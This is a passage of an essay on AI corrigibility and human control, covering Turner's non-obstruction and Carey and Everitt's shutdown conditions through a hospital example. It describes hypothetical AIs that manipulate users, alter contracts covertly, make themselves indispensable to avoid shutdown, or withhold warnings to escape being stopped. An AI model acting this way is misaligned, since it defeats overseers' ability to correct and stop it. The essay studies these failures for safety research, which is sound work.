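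Frankfurt begins with a case in which a man called Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to make him do it, but he acts on his earlier decision, and Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. One could reply that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty.

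Frankfurt changes the example to meet this reply. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would prefer not to reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if he can see that Jones is going to decide on something else. He would then use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide on the action and perform it. Black can tell what Jones will decide because, say, Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

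Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible for what he did, because Black played no part in it. But he also says of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." All that is up to Jones, in a way, is whether he acts on his own or because of Black.

Now suppose the hospital AI favours North and handles the building contracts. It reads the councillors' draft speeches, and if it saw that they were going to choose River, it would alter the contracts to send the builders to North. The councillors choose North for their own reasons, so the AI leaves the contracts alone. Residents who hate the site can fairly blame the council. But the council did not control where the hospital went, because its **option set** contained only North. An option set is the outcomes someone could bring about by choosing differently, given what everyone else, including the AI, would do.

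People can be responsible for a decision without controlling its outcome. A human signature on every decision shows who is accountable, but not whether the outcome would have been different if someone else had signed.

Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's conclusion about responsibility. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the "flicker of freedom" reply that Jones had a small alternative after all, because Black has to rely on some earlier sign, such as the twitch, which Jones could have avoided giving. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that Frankfurt's story should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the ordinary view that responsibility requires an ability to do otherwise. Neither reply would give the council control of the site. The councillors could have prompted the AI to intervene by writing speeches in favour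 of River, but the hospital would still have gone to North.

### Living under power that nobody uses

Black would have stepped in if Jones had been about to choose differently. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further, holding that people can be unfree under someone who would never step in. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which understands freedom as having no master.

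The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry describes a standard example, a well-meaning slave owner who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom were just the absence of interference, these slaves would be fairly free, and a slave would become freer as he got better at staying on the owner's good side. Republicans find this absurd, because the owner could start whipping the slaves tomorrow, and neither law nor custom would stop him. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis, whether or not it does.

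"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse to give her the keys tonight without dominating her, because she set the terms of his power.

The council could give the hospital AI a similar power, such as permission to refuse orders that would cut off a ward's air supply, and keep the right to withdraw that permission with a day's notice. The AI could then overrule the council in an emergency without dominating it. If the council could no longer withdraw the permission, the AI would be more like the slave owner, even if it had never refused an order.

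Republicans disagree about a case in between, where published rules reliably limit when the AI may refuse but the council cannot change those rules. Some say the AI does not dominate the council, because power is not arbitrary if it is constrained by effective rules that everyone knows. Others say the AI does dominate the council, because power is arbitrary unless the people affected control it themselves, directly or indirectly.

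*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's account to AI far more intelligent than humans. Many people who worry about such systems hope to make them friendly, so that they care about human interests, but Sparrow argues that this would make humans the pets of a kind owner. He thinks it would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted and act only on the answer, because citizens must also be able to remove their government, and humans could not remove a superintelligence. Nor would it be enough to guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people, since it still could if it wanted to. It would have to be unable to act against human interests, and he doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with such limits.

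Domination is only one of the ways in which people could lose power to AI. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes it from two others. In Bales's terms, people suffer domination when an AI has illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. (Moon and Boudreaux use "disenfranchisement" more narrowly, for people losing their places in a decision.)

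People can lose control in one sense while keeping it in another. In one of Bales's scenarios, AI systems take over most of the galaxy and leave humans in charge of the Earth. Humans could still live well, so they would not be incapacitated, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation became. A hospital AI that could overrule the council but never did, on the other hand, might dominate the council without making anyone's life worse or deciding anything for it.

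Bales also notes that power over people can be legitimate. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their benefit. An AI that schedules the council's votes so that North wins also has power over the council, because it leads the council to a site it would not otherwise have chosen. The council agreed to let the AI organise the votes, but not to let it influence which site won.

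### Does only actual interference matter?

Many people will feel that Pettit and Sparrow are worrying about nothing. If the AI never overrules the council, what has the council lost?

Critics since William Paley in 1785 have argued that freedom from domination is just an obscure name for security against interference. On this view, a slave owner's unused power matters because he may well use it. Pettit answers that people can be secure because their master is very unlikely to interfere or because they have no master, and that republicans care about the difference. They want to reduce the master's power, because improving his character would still leave him a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that interference matters too. Few people would want to live under rules that regulated the smallest details of their lives, even if nobody's power over them were arbitrary.

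Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him. If being under such power is reason enough not to want a friendly superintelligence, it also seems to be reason enough not to want God to exist. Someone who does want God to exist must therefore reject part of Sparrow's argument or find a relevant difference between God and the AI. Some people would accept the conclusion about God, but the comparison suggests that many find unchecked power tolerable when they can be certain that its holder is good, a certainty nobody has about an AI.

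The objection is weakest if it counts only interference that actually happens. Suppose two AIs watch the council vote for North and do nothing. The first would have blocked a vote for River, as Black would have done, while the second would have accepted any vote. Neither interfered, but only the second left the council able to get a hospital at River. Anyone who thinks this difference matters has to count the interference that other votes would have triggered.

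Once the objection does this, there is a good case that the council is in control of the site under the tolerant AI. The council will get whichever site it votes for, and Chin and colleagues require only that people can reliably achieve their goals. Pettit could accept this and still point out that the council does not control how long the arrangement lasts. If its goals changed, the tolerant AI could become the blocking one, and the council could not stop it from using its power.

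The council would also struggle to tell the two AIs apart. As long as it votes for sites that the AI favours, neither AI will overrule it, so their records will look the same. If the council could take away the AI's power to overrule it, it would no longer need to know which AI it had.

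## Does switching the AI on leave people able to reach their goals?

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a test called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive if people are at least as able to achieve every goal in a given set with the AI on as with it off. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) treat this as a way to make human control precise.

The two AIs watched the council vote for North. The tolerant one passes this test, but the blocking one fails because a council that wanted River would have been better off without it.

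### Attainable utility

A person's attainable utility for a goal is how well they could expect to do at that goal if they pursued it. To define it, Turner uses a function, pol, that takes a goal *P* and returns the person's policy for pursuing it. If *P* is painting walls blue, pol(*P*) is their best plan for painting walls blue. The AI has a policy too, *π*, but *π* can't depend directly on *P*, because the AI has no direct access to what the person wants. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals *S* if

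*V*(*P*, pol(*P*), on, *π*) ≥ *V*(*P*, pol(*P*), off, *π*) for every *P* in *S*

The left side is the person's expected score for *P* if the AI is on, and the right side is their expected score if it is off. Turner calls the difference the AI's impact on *P*, and calls the AI aligned with *P* if that impact is positive. Non-obstruction is therefore a weak kind of alignment with many goals at once.

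Turner allows for a small shortfall, so that trivial losses don't count. The comparison covers a limited period, such as a year, because after that some other new technology may have changed the world. The set of goals also leaves out silly ones, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, which every AI obstructs.

The definition doesn't require the AI to have goals or intentions, so it also applies to a calculator or a new employee. Turner thinks that calculators don't obstruct people who want to paint cars green, hoard pebbles or eat cake, and that the AI systems of 2020 didn't either.

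### Donuts, dogs and pancakes

Turner illustrates the definition with a game in which a person decides whether to switch on an AI. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends.

Turner's game has no numbers, but suppose three people with different tastes might play it. The table gives each person's attainable utility. When the AI chooses, a person's attainable utility is the value of that choice to them.

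| Favourite | AI off | AI picks donuts | AI picks dogs | AI picks pancakes | AI lets the person pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donuts | 10 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Dogs | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Pancakes | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Whichever option the AI always picks, somebody does worse than they would have without it. If it always picks pancakes, the pancake lover's score rises from 4 to 10, but the other two people's scores fall from 10 to 5. If it always picks donuts, the dog lover's score falls from 10 to 2. If it always picks dogs, the donut lover's score falls from 10 to 2, and the pancake lover also does worse, since they would have chosen donuts by themselves.

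This happens because the AI makes the same choice whoever is playing, so once it is on, what the person wants no longer affects the outcome.

In the last column, the game changes so that the person moves after the AI. The AI makes pancakes available, and the person chooses among all three. The AI still follows one fixed policy, but the person's choice depends on their tastes, and nobody scores lower than with the AI off. Turner also describes an AI that would do more of the work. At each turn, the person would tell it which goal to pursue, and it would do whatever was best for that goal.

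A hospital AI that signed the building contract by itself would be like the AI that picks. If the hospital AI instead prepared plans for all three sites and waited for the vote, it would be like the one that lets the person pick.

### What a spike looks like

People have far more than three possible goals. Turner draws graphs with goals along the bottom, including paperclips, blue paint, torture and whatever humans actually value. The height of a line at each goal shows people's attainable utility for that goal.

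When the AI is off, the line is nearly flat, since people can do moderately well at most things if they try. Each point shows what they could achieve if they tried for that particular goal, so the line is not a forecast of what will happen.

One graph shows an AI that specialises in painting things blue, helps with many other goals, and refuses to go along with torture. The AI's line is above the "off" line for most goals, rises highest at blue paint, and drops steeply at torture. Turner would call this AI non-obstructive for every goal except torture.

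Another graph shows a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The line rises sharply at paperclips and is almost zero everywhere else. Turner calls this a spike, and expects most AIs that are very good at maximising a reward to produce one. Their designers would have to place the spike exactly on what people value, because a near miss would be a disaster. With an AI that is non-obstructive for a wide range of goals, designers who got something slightly wrong could try again.

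### Why Turner wants corrigible AI

Turner argues that people want corrigible AI because they don't know exactly what they value, so they can't build an AI that simply pursues it. If a corrigible AI starts making pancakes, a dog lover and a donut lover can correct it in different ways. Their corrections depend on their goals even when the AI's original policy does not.

On this view, corrigibility is a means to non-obstruction, and it may not be enough. An AI might never resist correction but act too fast for anyone to correct it.

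Corrigibility isn't strictly necessary either. Turner imagines an AI that hides, compensates people for the little energy it uses, and destroys itself once they have built a friendly AI. People would be no worse off, even though they couldn't correct it. Another imaginary AI, which people also can't correct, greatly increases their ability to achieve their goals and then leaves the future to them. Turner thinks it would be odd to complain that this AI was incorrigible. In practice, designers could hardly be sure in advance that they had built such an AI, so Turner would still want one they could modify.

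Carey and Everitt later proved a close link between non-obstruction and obedience to shutdown orders, which holds under certain conditions.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought people could get more than non-obstruction from an AI they can correct. Non-obstruction only means that they will be no worse off. If the AI is slow enough, they can keep correcting it until it actively helps them. Turner agreed that something like this might be true, but wanted to know what else it would require, such as how intelligent the people would have to be.

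### Outcomes and intentions

Shah also pointed out that non-obstruction concerns what happens in the world and not what the AI is trying to do, whereas Christiano's idea of corrigibility is about how the AI's mind works. Shah saw a major benefit in Christiano's idea, because an AI with the right intentions would hopefully keep them wherever people used it. A hospital AI that obstructs nobody might obstruct many people if the council put it in charge of the roads, and people could not predict this from its record at the hospital. Turner agreed that an AI's surroundings would matter less if it had good intentions.

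The definition considers only outcomes, so it includes accidents. Turner gives the example of a friendly AI whose activation happens to detonate a nuclear bomb through a long chain of unlikely events. Under the definition this AI is obstructive, an odd result that Turner accepts as a consequence of defining obstruction by its effects. The result is less odd in a definition of control, because the survivors would be much less able to achieve their goals, whatever the AI had intended. Armstrong and Levinstein would have ignored the explosion because nobody could have predicted it, just as they ignored the apricots that swung an election.

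### What does "off" mean?

The comparison depends on its baseline, so an AI can look harmless because the alternative is terrible. Suppose another, unfriendly AI will soon kill everyone unless this one is switched on. If this one would also kill everyone, switching it on leaves them no worse off, so it counts as non-obstructive.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, raised a related problem. If people left this AI off, they might switch on a very similar one instead. The comparison would then show almost no difference, whatever the two AIs did. This could easily happen to the council. If every supplier's system would have left Hill off the shortlist, buying this one made no difference to the council's chances of getting Hill.

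Turner replied that the "off" case should be what people could reasonably achieve using their own power. One could keep later catastrophes out of the comparison by imagining that people pursue the goal for only, say, a month.

Turner also discusses a slower version of the problem. Suppose people switch on a series of AIs that try to make them click on advertisements, and each makes it slightly harder to achieve most other goals. By the time people consider the last one, their lives are already bad, so switching it on seems to do little further damage. Even the small shortfall that Turner allows could add up this way. If each AI preserved 98% of what people could achieve before it, they could achieve less than half of what they originally could after 35 of them.

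For such cases, Turner would compare the world with an earlier one, such as that of the early twenty-first century, which would expose the accumulated loss. But an AI could then take away anything people had gained since that date and still pass the test. Turner's replies are sensible, but they are less simple than comparing the AI on with the AI off, because somebody has to decide which imagined world is the fair comparison, as in the research on side effects.

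### Which goals, and whose?

Somebody also has to choose the set *S*. If it contains every possible goal, no AI can pass, because any irreversible act makes some goal impossible. Turner notes that such an act doesn't necessarily interfere with most goals that matter. But if the set is too small, an AI can pass while ruining something its designers forgot to include. An AI that took over the world to enforce people's current values would pass if the set held only those values. Turner counts such a takeover as obstructing most goals, including ones people may come to have later.

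The set also has to specify whose goals count. Turner's game has only one human, but the hospital affects councillors, patients, landowners and taxpayers. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studied simulated assistants that increased a user's "empowerment", a measure of how much someone's actions can affect their surroundings. In 106 of the simulated layouts, the assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both parties' empowerment, the bystander's rose in 52% of those layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. Across all 106 layouts, however, the user earned less reward than before. An AI that avoids obstructing bystanders may therefore be less useful to the person who switched it on.

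People also may not have goals of the kind the definition requires. The definition assumes that a goal gives every outcome a score, and that a person has a plan for each goal. Turner calls this unrealistic and says the idea may stop making sense without it. One might then have to ask whether the AI is trying not to obstruct people.

### How capable are the people?

The result also depends on how capable people are. Turner observes that if people were far more intelligent, even a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might barely affect them, because they could stop it from getting in their way. The same AI would be catastrophic for ordinary people. This dependence is reasonable, since a locked door only obstructs people who can't open it.

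The test is hard to apply because nobody can write down what people would do to pursue each goal they might have. Turner agrees that the calculation is impossible in practice.

It is also unclear whether pol gives the best plan available to people or what they would really do, mistakes included. Turner describes an AI that gives someone a lot of money and shuts itself off, which should help them whether they want to achieve some goal or its opposite. A critic on the Alignment Forum answered that the person might spend the money on software with a hidden bug that made it pursue the opposite of what they wanted, leaving them worse off than if they had never received the money.

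If the definition assumes that people will make good use of what the AI gives them, an AI can pass by creating opportunities that benefit perfect planners but are disastrous for everyone else. The critic compared this to putting people "on a knife-edge between chasms" and blaming them when they fall. If the definition instead uses what people would actually do, their mistakes become part of the baseline, which leads to the critic's main objection.

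### When the spike was already there

Turner's "off" line is nearly flat. The critic expected spikes there too, because people may develop other powerful technologies without this AI and use them to pursue the wrong goal. In the critic's example, people hastily build a permanent paradise for fans of 1980s hairstyles and later regret it. Anyone who really wanted such a paradise would do extremely well with the AI off.

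A non-obstructive AI must let that person do at least as well with it on as with it off. It can't persuade people to slow down and think if the delay would make the hairstyle paradise any worse. It might even have to help them lock in a slightly improved version of their mistake before they noticed the mistake. Under this rule, an AI that adds 1 point for one goal and nothing for the others is acceptable, but an AI that takes 1 point from that goal and adds 10 for every other is not.

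Turner agreed that non-obstruction would preserve such spikes and that people could do better, but doubted that the "off" line would have many. Each point on that line assumes that people are pursuing the goal it represents, so the hairstyle paradise could shape the whole line only if people would build it whatever their goal. The critic said that this could happen for a smaller group of goals, because people can try hard to achieve something and still fail catastrophically, and that without this danger there would be no alignment problem.

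The same objection applies to information. Suppose the council will eventually care most about either short journeys or room to expand, but can't yet tell which. Without the AI, it would build at River, which scores 100 for journeys and 40 for expansion. The AI knows of a design that would score 99 for journeys and 90 for expansion. A council unsure of its priorities would surely want to hear about this design, and would probably choose it. But if the council turned out to care most about short journeys, the design would leave it one point worse off than River, so the strict rule forbids the AI to mention it.

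The critic suggested comparing the AI with people who had all its knowledge but had the AI switched off. This would remove the AI's reason to hide what it knew. The critic soon doubted this would work, because people often lack that knowledge and the AI's plans might rely on them having it.

After talking to each other, the two agreed that the problem was real and that a margin would clear up the likely cases. An AI might have to preserve only 98% of what people could achieve without it. It could then tell the council about the compromise, which preserves 99%. They had no method for setting the margin, however, and if the compromise scored 95 for journeys and 90 for expansion, the AI would have to keep quiet again. The critic had also proposed adding up attainable utility over all the goals, so that a large gain on one could outweigh a small loss on another, but later decided that this looked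 nothing like corrigibility. (*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a related idea, in which an AI's objective combines the power of many people.)

Turner defended non-obstruction more broadly as a way to understand what people want from corrigibility. He said no AI should follow it as a rule, just as nobody would use Kepler's laws as a plan for reaching the Moon. This answers the worry that an AI might hide information in order to comply, but it doesn't make the test's result right. An AI that told the council about the compromise with a score of 95 would still count as obstructing it, and few people would say the council had lost control by learning about a better building.

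### What the test makes of the hospital

The flood report passes the non-obstruction test. A council that wants a working hospital does better with the report than without it, and one that wants River for some other reason can still vote for River. A landowner who hoped to sell the River site does worse, so the AI passes only if the set of goals leaves out that one. This fits the ordinary judgment that the council is in control. But an AI that knew about the floods and kept quiet could also pass, because non-obstruction doesn't require it to help and the council might have been just as ignorant without it. The silent AI would fail if the council had relied on it instead of hiring a hydrologist.

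The AI with the loaded shortlist fails if the council would otherwise have considered Hill, because a council whose goals Hill serves best now ends up with North. This result depends on judging the AI by how the council really behaves. If the council instead followed its best possible plan, it would check the list for missing sites and lose nothing, so the AI would pass. The AI would also pass if a human clerk would have left Hill off the list, because it would not have made matters worse, even though the council would have no more control over the choice. Non-obstruction measures what the AI changed, so people can have very little control even when every AI around them passes.

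When the AI persuades the councillors to care more about running costs, whether it obstructs them again depends on how one predicts their behaviour. Suppose they begin with the goal of short journeys. If pol describes what they would really do, they sit through months of briefings and vote for North, which serves that goal worse than River. The AI has obstructed them, even though they are pleased with the result. Turner counts manipulation as obstruction for this sort of reason, and also proposes a more specific test for manipulation. But on this reading of pol, a town treasurer who changed the councillors' minds with good arguments would also obstruct them. If pol instead describes the best plan for short journeys, the councillors ignore the briefings and vote for River, and neither the AI nor the treasurer obstructs anyone.

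The indispensable manager is the hardest case for the definition. The town may be better at treating patients than if its hospital had never switched on the AI, but less able to replace the AI after two years. The AI therefore fails the definition if the set of goals includes "being able to do without the AI later" and the comparison covers more than the single year Turner suggests.

Carey and Everitt use a different baseline, in which the AI is shut down after it has already had a chance to act. Stopping the hospital AI at that point would kill patients, so the council does better at almost any goal by leaving it on, and the AI easily passes the test for non-obstruction. The more harm a shutdown would do, the more easily the AI passes. Carey and Everitt point out that a non-obstructive AI can avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable.

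## Can people stop the AI, and can they tell when they should?

People can stop an AI safely if it obeys the order to stop, they know when to give that order, and stopping does no harm. Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability by these three requirements. Non-obstruction doesn't require that stopping be harmless, which is why the indispensable hospital AI could pass that test so easily.

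Shutdown instructability is also narrower than non-obstruction, because it concerns only the instruction to shut down. But it comes with a proof that the average outcome for people with this kind of control will be neutral or better by their own standards.

### The shutdown problem

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, observes that calling an AI controllable presumably means that its overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what it does. Carey and Everitt therefore use a causal diagram, in which an arrow from *X* to *Y* means that *Y* depends on *X*. Their shutdown problem contains this chain:

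*D*₁ → *H* → *D*₂ → *S* → *U*

- *D*₁ is what the AI does before anyone decides whether to stop it, such as reporting to the council on the state of the wards.
- *H* is the human's request. *H* = 0 means "stop" and *H* = 1 means "carry on".
- *D*₂ is the AI's response to the request.
- *S* is whether the AI really stops. *S* = 0 means that it has stopped, along with any other AI systems it has created.
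- *U* is how well things turn out for the human, with zero as the neutral level.

How an AI responds when told to stop is separate from whether it actually stops. It might agree to stop after copying part of its work to other systems that nobody can switch off. Or a person might unplug the AI, which would stop it regardless of what it had chosen to do.

The chain contains only one request, but a council would oversee a hospital AI for years. Carey and Everitt treat each moment as a separate shutdown problem, in which *D*₁ covers everything the AI has done so far. Two years after the hospital opens, *D*₁ therefore includes all the work the staff have let the AI do for them.

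### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An AI is **obedient** if

*P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1

In words, the AI is certain to stop if the human tells it to. Here do(*H* = 0) means somebody sets the request to "stop" directly, whatever the human would otherwise have asked for, so the AI must be ready to obey even orders that are never given. Carey and Everitt also describe a weaker kind of obedience, which covers only the orders people might really give. An AI that would ignore an order to stop, but has made sure the council never gives one, is obedient only in the weaker sense. It resembles the AI that would have blocked a vote for River but never needed to.

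The human is **vigilant** if

*E*[*U* | *i*] < *E*[*U*ₛₜₒₚ | *i*] implies *H* = 0

Here *i* is everything the human knows when making the request, *E* is the average over what might happen, and *U*ₛₜₒₚ is how well things would turn out if the AI stopped. A vigilant human asks for a stop whenever stopping would be better on average, given what they know. They may also ask for unnecessary stops. A council that always says "stop" is therefore vigilant, but it gets little use out of its AI.

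The averages depend on what the AI will actually do, not on what the human believes it will do. If the AI has charmed the council into ignoring clear signs of trouble, the council is not vigilant. Carey and Everitt count this as a failure of the AI, because a shutdown instructable AI has to ensure that its overseer is vigilant.

Finally, an AI is **cautious** if

*E*[*U*ₛₜₒₚ] ≥ 0

This means that stopping the AI would, on average, leave the human at the neutral level or above.

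### The chatbot that wants to keep talking

Carey and Everitt's running example is a very capable chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Half of its users are better off talking to it and half are worse off. During the conversation, the chatbot can manipulate a user who would have asked it to stop into asking it to continue, and vice versa. The chatbot then decides whether to stop.

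If *l* is 1 for a user who benefits from the conversation and 0 for one who doesn't, the user's payoff is

*u* = *s*(2*l* − 1)

Carrying on (*s* = 1) therefore gives 1 to a user who benefits and −1 to one who doesn't. Stopping (*s* = 0) gives everyone 0. Carey and Everitt discuss the policies in the top two rows of this table, and the other two rows follow from the same payoffs.

| Policy | User who benefits | User who doesn't | Average |
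|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Says "carry on", and it does: 1 | Says "stop", and it does: 0 | ½ |
| Manipulate and invert | Says "stop", but it carries on: 1 | Says "carry on", but it stops: 0 | ½ |
| Manipulate and obey | Says "stop", and it does: 0 | Says "carry on", and it does: −1 | −½ |
| Respect and ignore | Says "carry on", and it does: 1 | Says "stop", but it carries on: −1 | 0 |

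Obedience is not enough, because the chatbot that manipulates and obeys does exactly what each user says, yet its users lose on average because it has made them say the wrong thing. Users of the chatbot that respects and ignores know when to ask for a stop, but it doesn't stop when they ask. Its average of zero depends on half the users benefiting. If only a quarter did, the average would fall to −½, while the chatbot that respects and obeys would average ¼.

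The manipulate-invert chatbot works out what each user needs, talks them into asking for the opposite, and then disobeys them, so they get what they needed. Judged by these payoffs, it is as good as the chatbot that respects and obeys.

Suppose that users come to care only about being obeyed. They get 1 if the chatbot does what they asked and −1 if it doesn't. The manipulate-invert chatbot always disobeys, so its users average −1. If it had stopped, the half who had asked for a stop would have got 1 and the rest −1, for an average of 0, so these users would be better off with the chatbot switched off. Under the respect-obey policy they would average 1.

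The manipulate-invert chatbot therefore served its users well, but they were not in control. Their requests affected its behavior, as Carey's remark about controllability requires, but it did the opposite of what they asked.

Carey and Everitt call an AI **shutdown aligned** if it stops whenever stopping would be better for the human, whether or not the human asks. The manipulate-invert chatbot is shutdown aligned. Every shutdown instructable AI is also shutdown aligned, because its overseer asks it to stop whenever stopping would be better, and it obeys.

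Shutdown alignment has the practical advantage that nobody has to keep watch. Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, and Carey and Everitt accept that this may sometimes be impractical, as it would be for a council that had to monitor the beds every night. But they also prove that the two properties become similar when an AI is unsure what its overseer wants, so the difference matters most when an AI is confident that it knows better. If an unsure AI is cautious, doesn't stop every time, and can reliably stop itself, it can only be shutdown aligned by letting a vigilant overseer decide and then obeying.

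### Why the three conditions are enough

The proof that shutdown instructability protects people is short. Take any situation in which the human would do better if the AI stopped. A vigilant human asks it to stop and an obedient AI does so, which gives the human exactly what stopping would bring. In every other situation, letting the AI carry on is at least as good as stopping it. Averaged over all the situations, the human therefore does at least as well as if the AI always stopped. Caution puts that at zero or above, so

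*E*[*U*] ≥ *E*[*U*ₛₜₒₚ] ≥ 0

Obedience and vigilance establish the inequality on the left, and caution establishes the one on the right.

The guarantee concerns only averages, so some people may still do badly. The chatbot that ignores its users' requests averages zero and therefore meets the standard for benefit, although half its users are worse off for talking to it. Somebody also has to decide where zero lies. Carey and Everitt point out that one can shift any scale so that zero marks the required level. The shift is mathematically harmless, but somebody must still choose that level. The council might set zero at the health of the town before it had a hospital, or at the health of a town with an ordinary hospital and no AI, and the same AI could be cautious by one standard but reckless by the other.

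Caution is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Carey and Everitt describe a cautious AI as one that people can always stop without loss, but their formula requires only that stopping it causes no loss on average. The hospital AI could still count as cautious if stopping it would be harmless on most nights but fatal during a heatwave.

### What obedience and vigilance guarantee

Carey and Everitt base their version of non-obstruction on the left-hand inequality, *E*[*U*] ≥ *E*[*U*ₛₜₒₚ]. An AI is non-obstructive if the inequality still holds when the human's values change and their behaviour changes to match. Equality is allowed because an AI that always stops at once can never do better than stopping. A strict inequality would wrongly class that AI as obstructive.

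Their Theorem 14 states that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if a human who was vigilant before it is still vigilant afterwards. The theorem doesn't cover changes that fail this condition. For example, someone who enjoys talking to the chatbot has no need to watch for trouble, but if they came to dislike it and still paid no attention, they would fail to ask for a stop when they should.

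One direction of the proof is much like the earlier one. If the AI is obedient and the human remains vigilant after the change, the human will still do at least as well as they would have if the AI had stopped.

For the other direction, suppose the AI would disobey in one rare situation. Carey and Everitt imagine a human who asks it to stop in that situation, and for whom being disobeyed is so bad that it outweighs everything the AI does well. This human would be better off if the AI stopped, so the AI obstructs them. A similar argument applies to a lapse in vigilance.

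Michael Dennis suggested in a comment on Turner's proposal that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive, and the theorem partly confirms this. The theorem is consistent with Turner's example of an AI that nobody can correct but that leaves people far more able to achieve their goals, because they cover different sets of values. Turner leaves out silly goals, but the theorem includes everyone who remains vigilant, and Turner's AI would obstruct any of them who regarded a single ignored order as a catastrophe.

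This is also why the conditions are so strict. An AI that ignored one order in a million would fail, because somebody could conceivably care enough about that one order. How much this matters in practice depends on the order. A council might well consider it catastrophic if the hospital AI ignored a command during a fire, but probably not if it ignored one when nothing was at stake.

### Avoiding a stop by becoming indispensable

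Theorem 14 does not mention caution, which leaves an AI a way to avoid being stopped. Suppose a good week under the hospital AI scores 10 for the town and a bad week scores -20. In the first month, the staff can still run the building by hand, so stopping the AI scores 0. A vigilant council stops the AI when it sees a bad week coming.

Two years later, nobody remembers how to run the building, and stopping the AI would lead to patients' deaths and score −100. The council again sees a bad week coming. Letting the AI continue will score −20, which is better than −100, so a vigilant council lets it continue. The AI would have obeyed an order to stop, and the council was right not to give one. The AI is also non-obstructive, because −20 is well above −100. Only caution fails, because stopping now scores far below zero.

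Caution depends on what would happen if the AI stopped, whether or not the AI planned for people to depend on it. To remain cautious, the hospital AI would have had to make sure the hospital could cope without it, perhaps by insisting that the staff run a ward by hand every month.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that the authority to shut a system down may be useless once essential services depend on it, but it also notes that delegation alone does not amount to losing control. People may still have effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On this view, the council's mistake was letting every alternative disappear, rather than handing the building over to an AI. The council could have prevented this on its own by paying for the training or keeping a second supplier under contract.

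Much also depends on what counts as stopping. Carey and Everitt, like Critch and Krueger, think a shutdown should ideally include a responsible handover. If stopping means a six-month handover, the hospital AI may still be cautious after two years. But then the council can't stop it quickly, and the handover will finish long after the bad week is over.

### Knowing when to ask

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance is the hardest condition to secure. Their theorem requires it to hold with certainty, and they expect some existing methods to fall short. They suggest several that might help. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the overseer, an AI could learn to explain the consequences of what it proposes, and researchers could use interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, to detect lies.

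A deeper problem is that both vigilance and caution refer to *U*, the human's true values. Carey and Everitt propose a simple algorithm in which the AI pursues its task as well as it can while meeting all three conditions. To run it exactly, the designers would have to give the AI a correct account of *U*. If they had one, they could build an AI that pursued *U* directly, and they would have much less need to instruct it. But corrigibility was supposed to protect people when designers get *U* wrong. Armstrong makes a similar complaint, that strong corrigibility requires solving the problem of human values.

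The objection weakens the algorithm more than the definition. A doctor can know what health is without being able to build a machine that measures it. Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate the two conditions without a full account of *U*. For example, having the AI prefer actions with small or reversible effects would help with caution. It is still an open question how close the approximation has to be.

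The definition also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable AI could influence its overseer's mood, preferences or instructions about matters other than stopping, if it did enough good to make up for the harm. Their example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would not stop it, because they would lose the cure. An AI might even manipulate people into being vigilant.

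They argue, however, that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or silence to avoid being stopped. This seems right about threats, since an AI that could carry out a serious threat to punish people for stopping it would not be cautious. The claim is less clear for silence. Suppose the hospital AI's plans score 10 on nine nights out of ten and -50 on the tenth, while stopping scores 0. If the AI warns the council about the bad nights, the council stops it on those nights and averages 9. If the AI says nothing, the council can't tell the nights apart. Letting it run every night averages 4, which is better than stopping it, so the council counts as vigilant when it never asks for a stop.

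The silent AI is also obedient and cautious, so it is shutdown instructable, even though its silence has kept the council from stopping it on the nights when stopping it mattered. An AI that reported every evening that all was well would also meet the definition. The definition ensures that people use the information they have well, but not that they have enough of it.

### An AI that defers to whoever is watching

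Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that Carey and Everitt's approach assumes access to an explicit measure of human utility, which limits its practical use. Nayebi instead gives the AI five separate objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
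5. Do the task.

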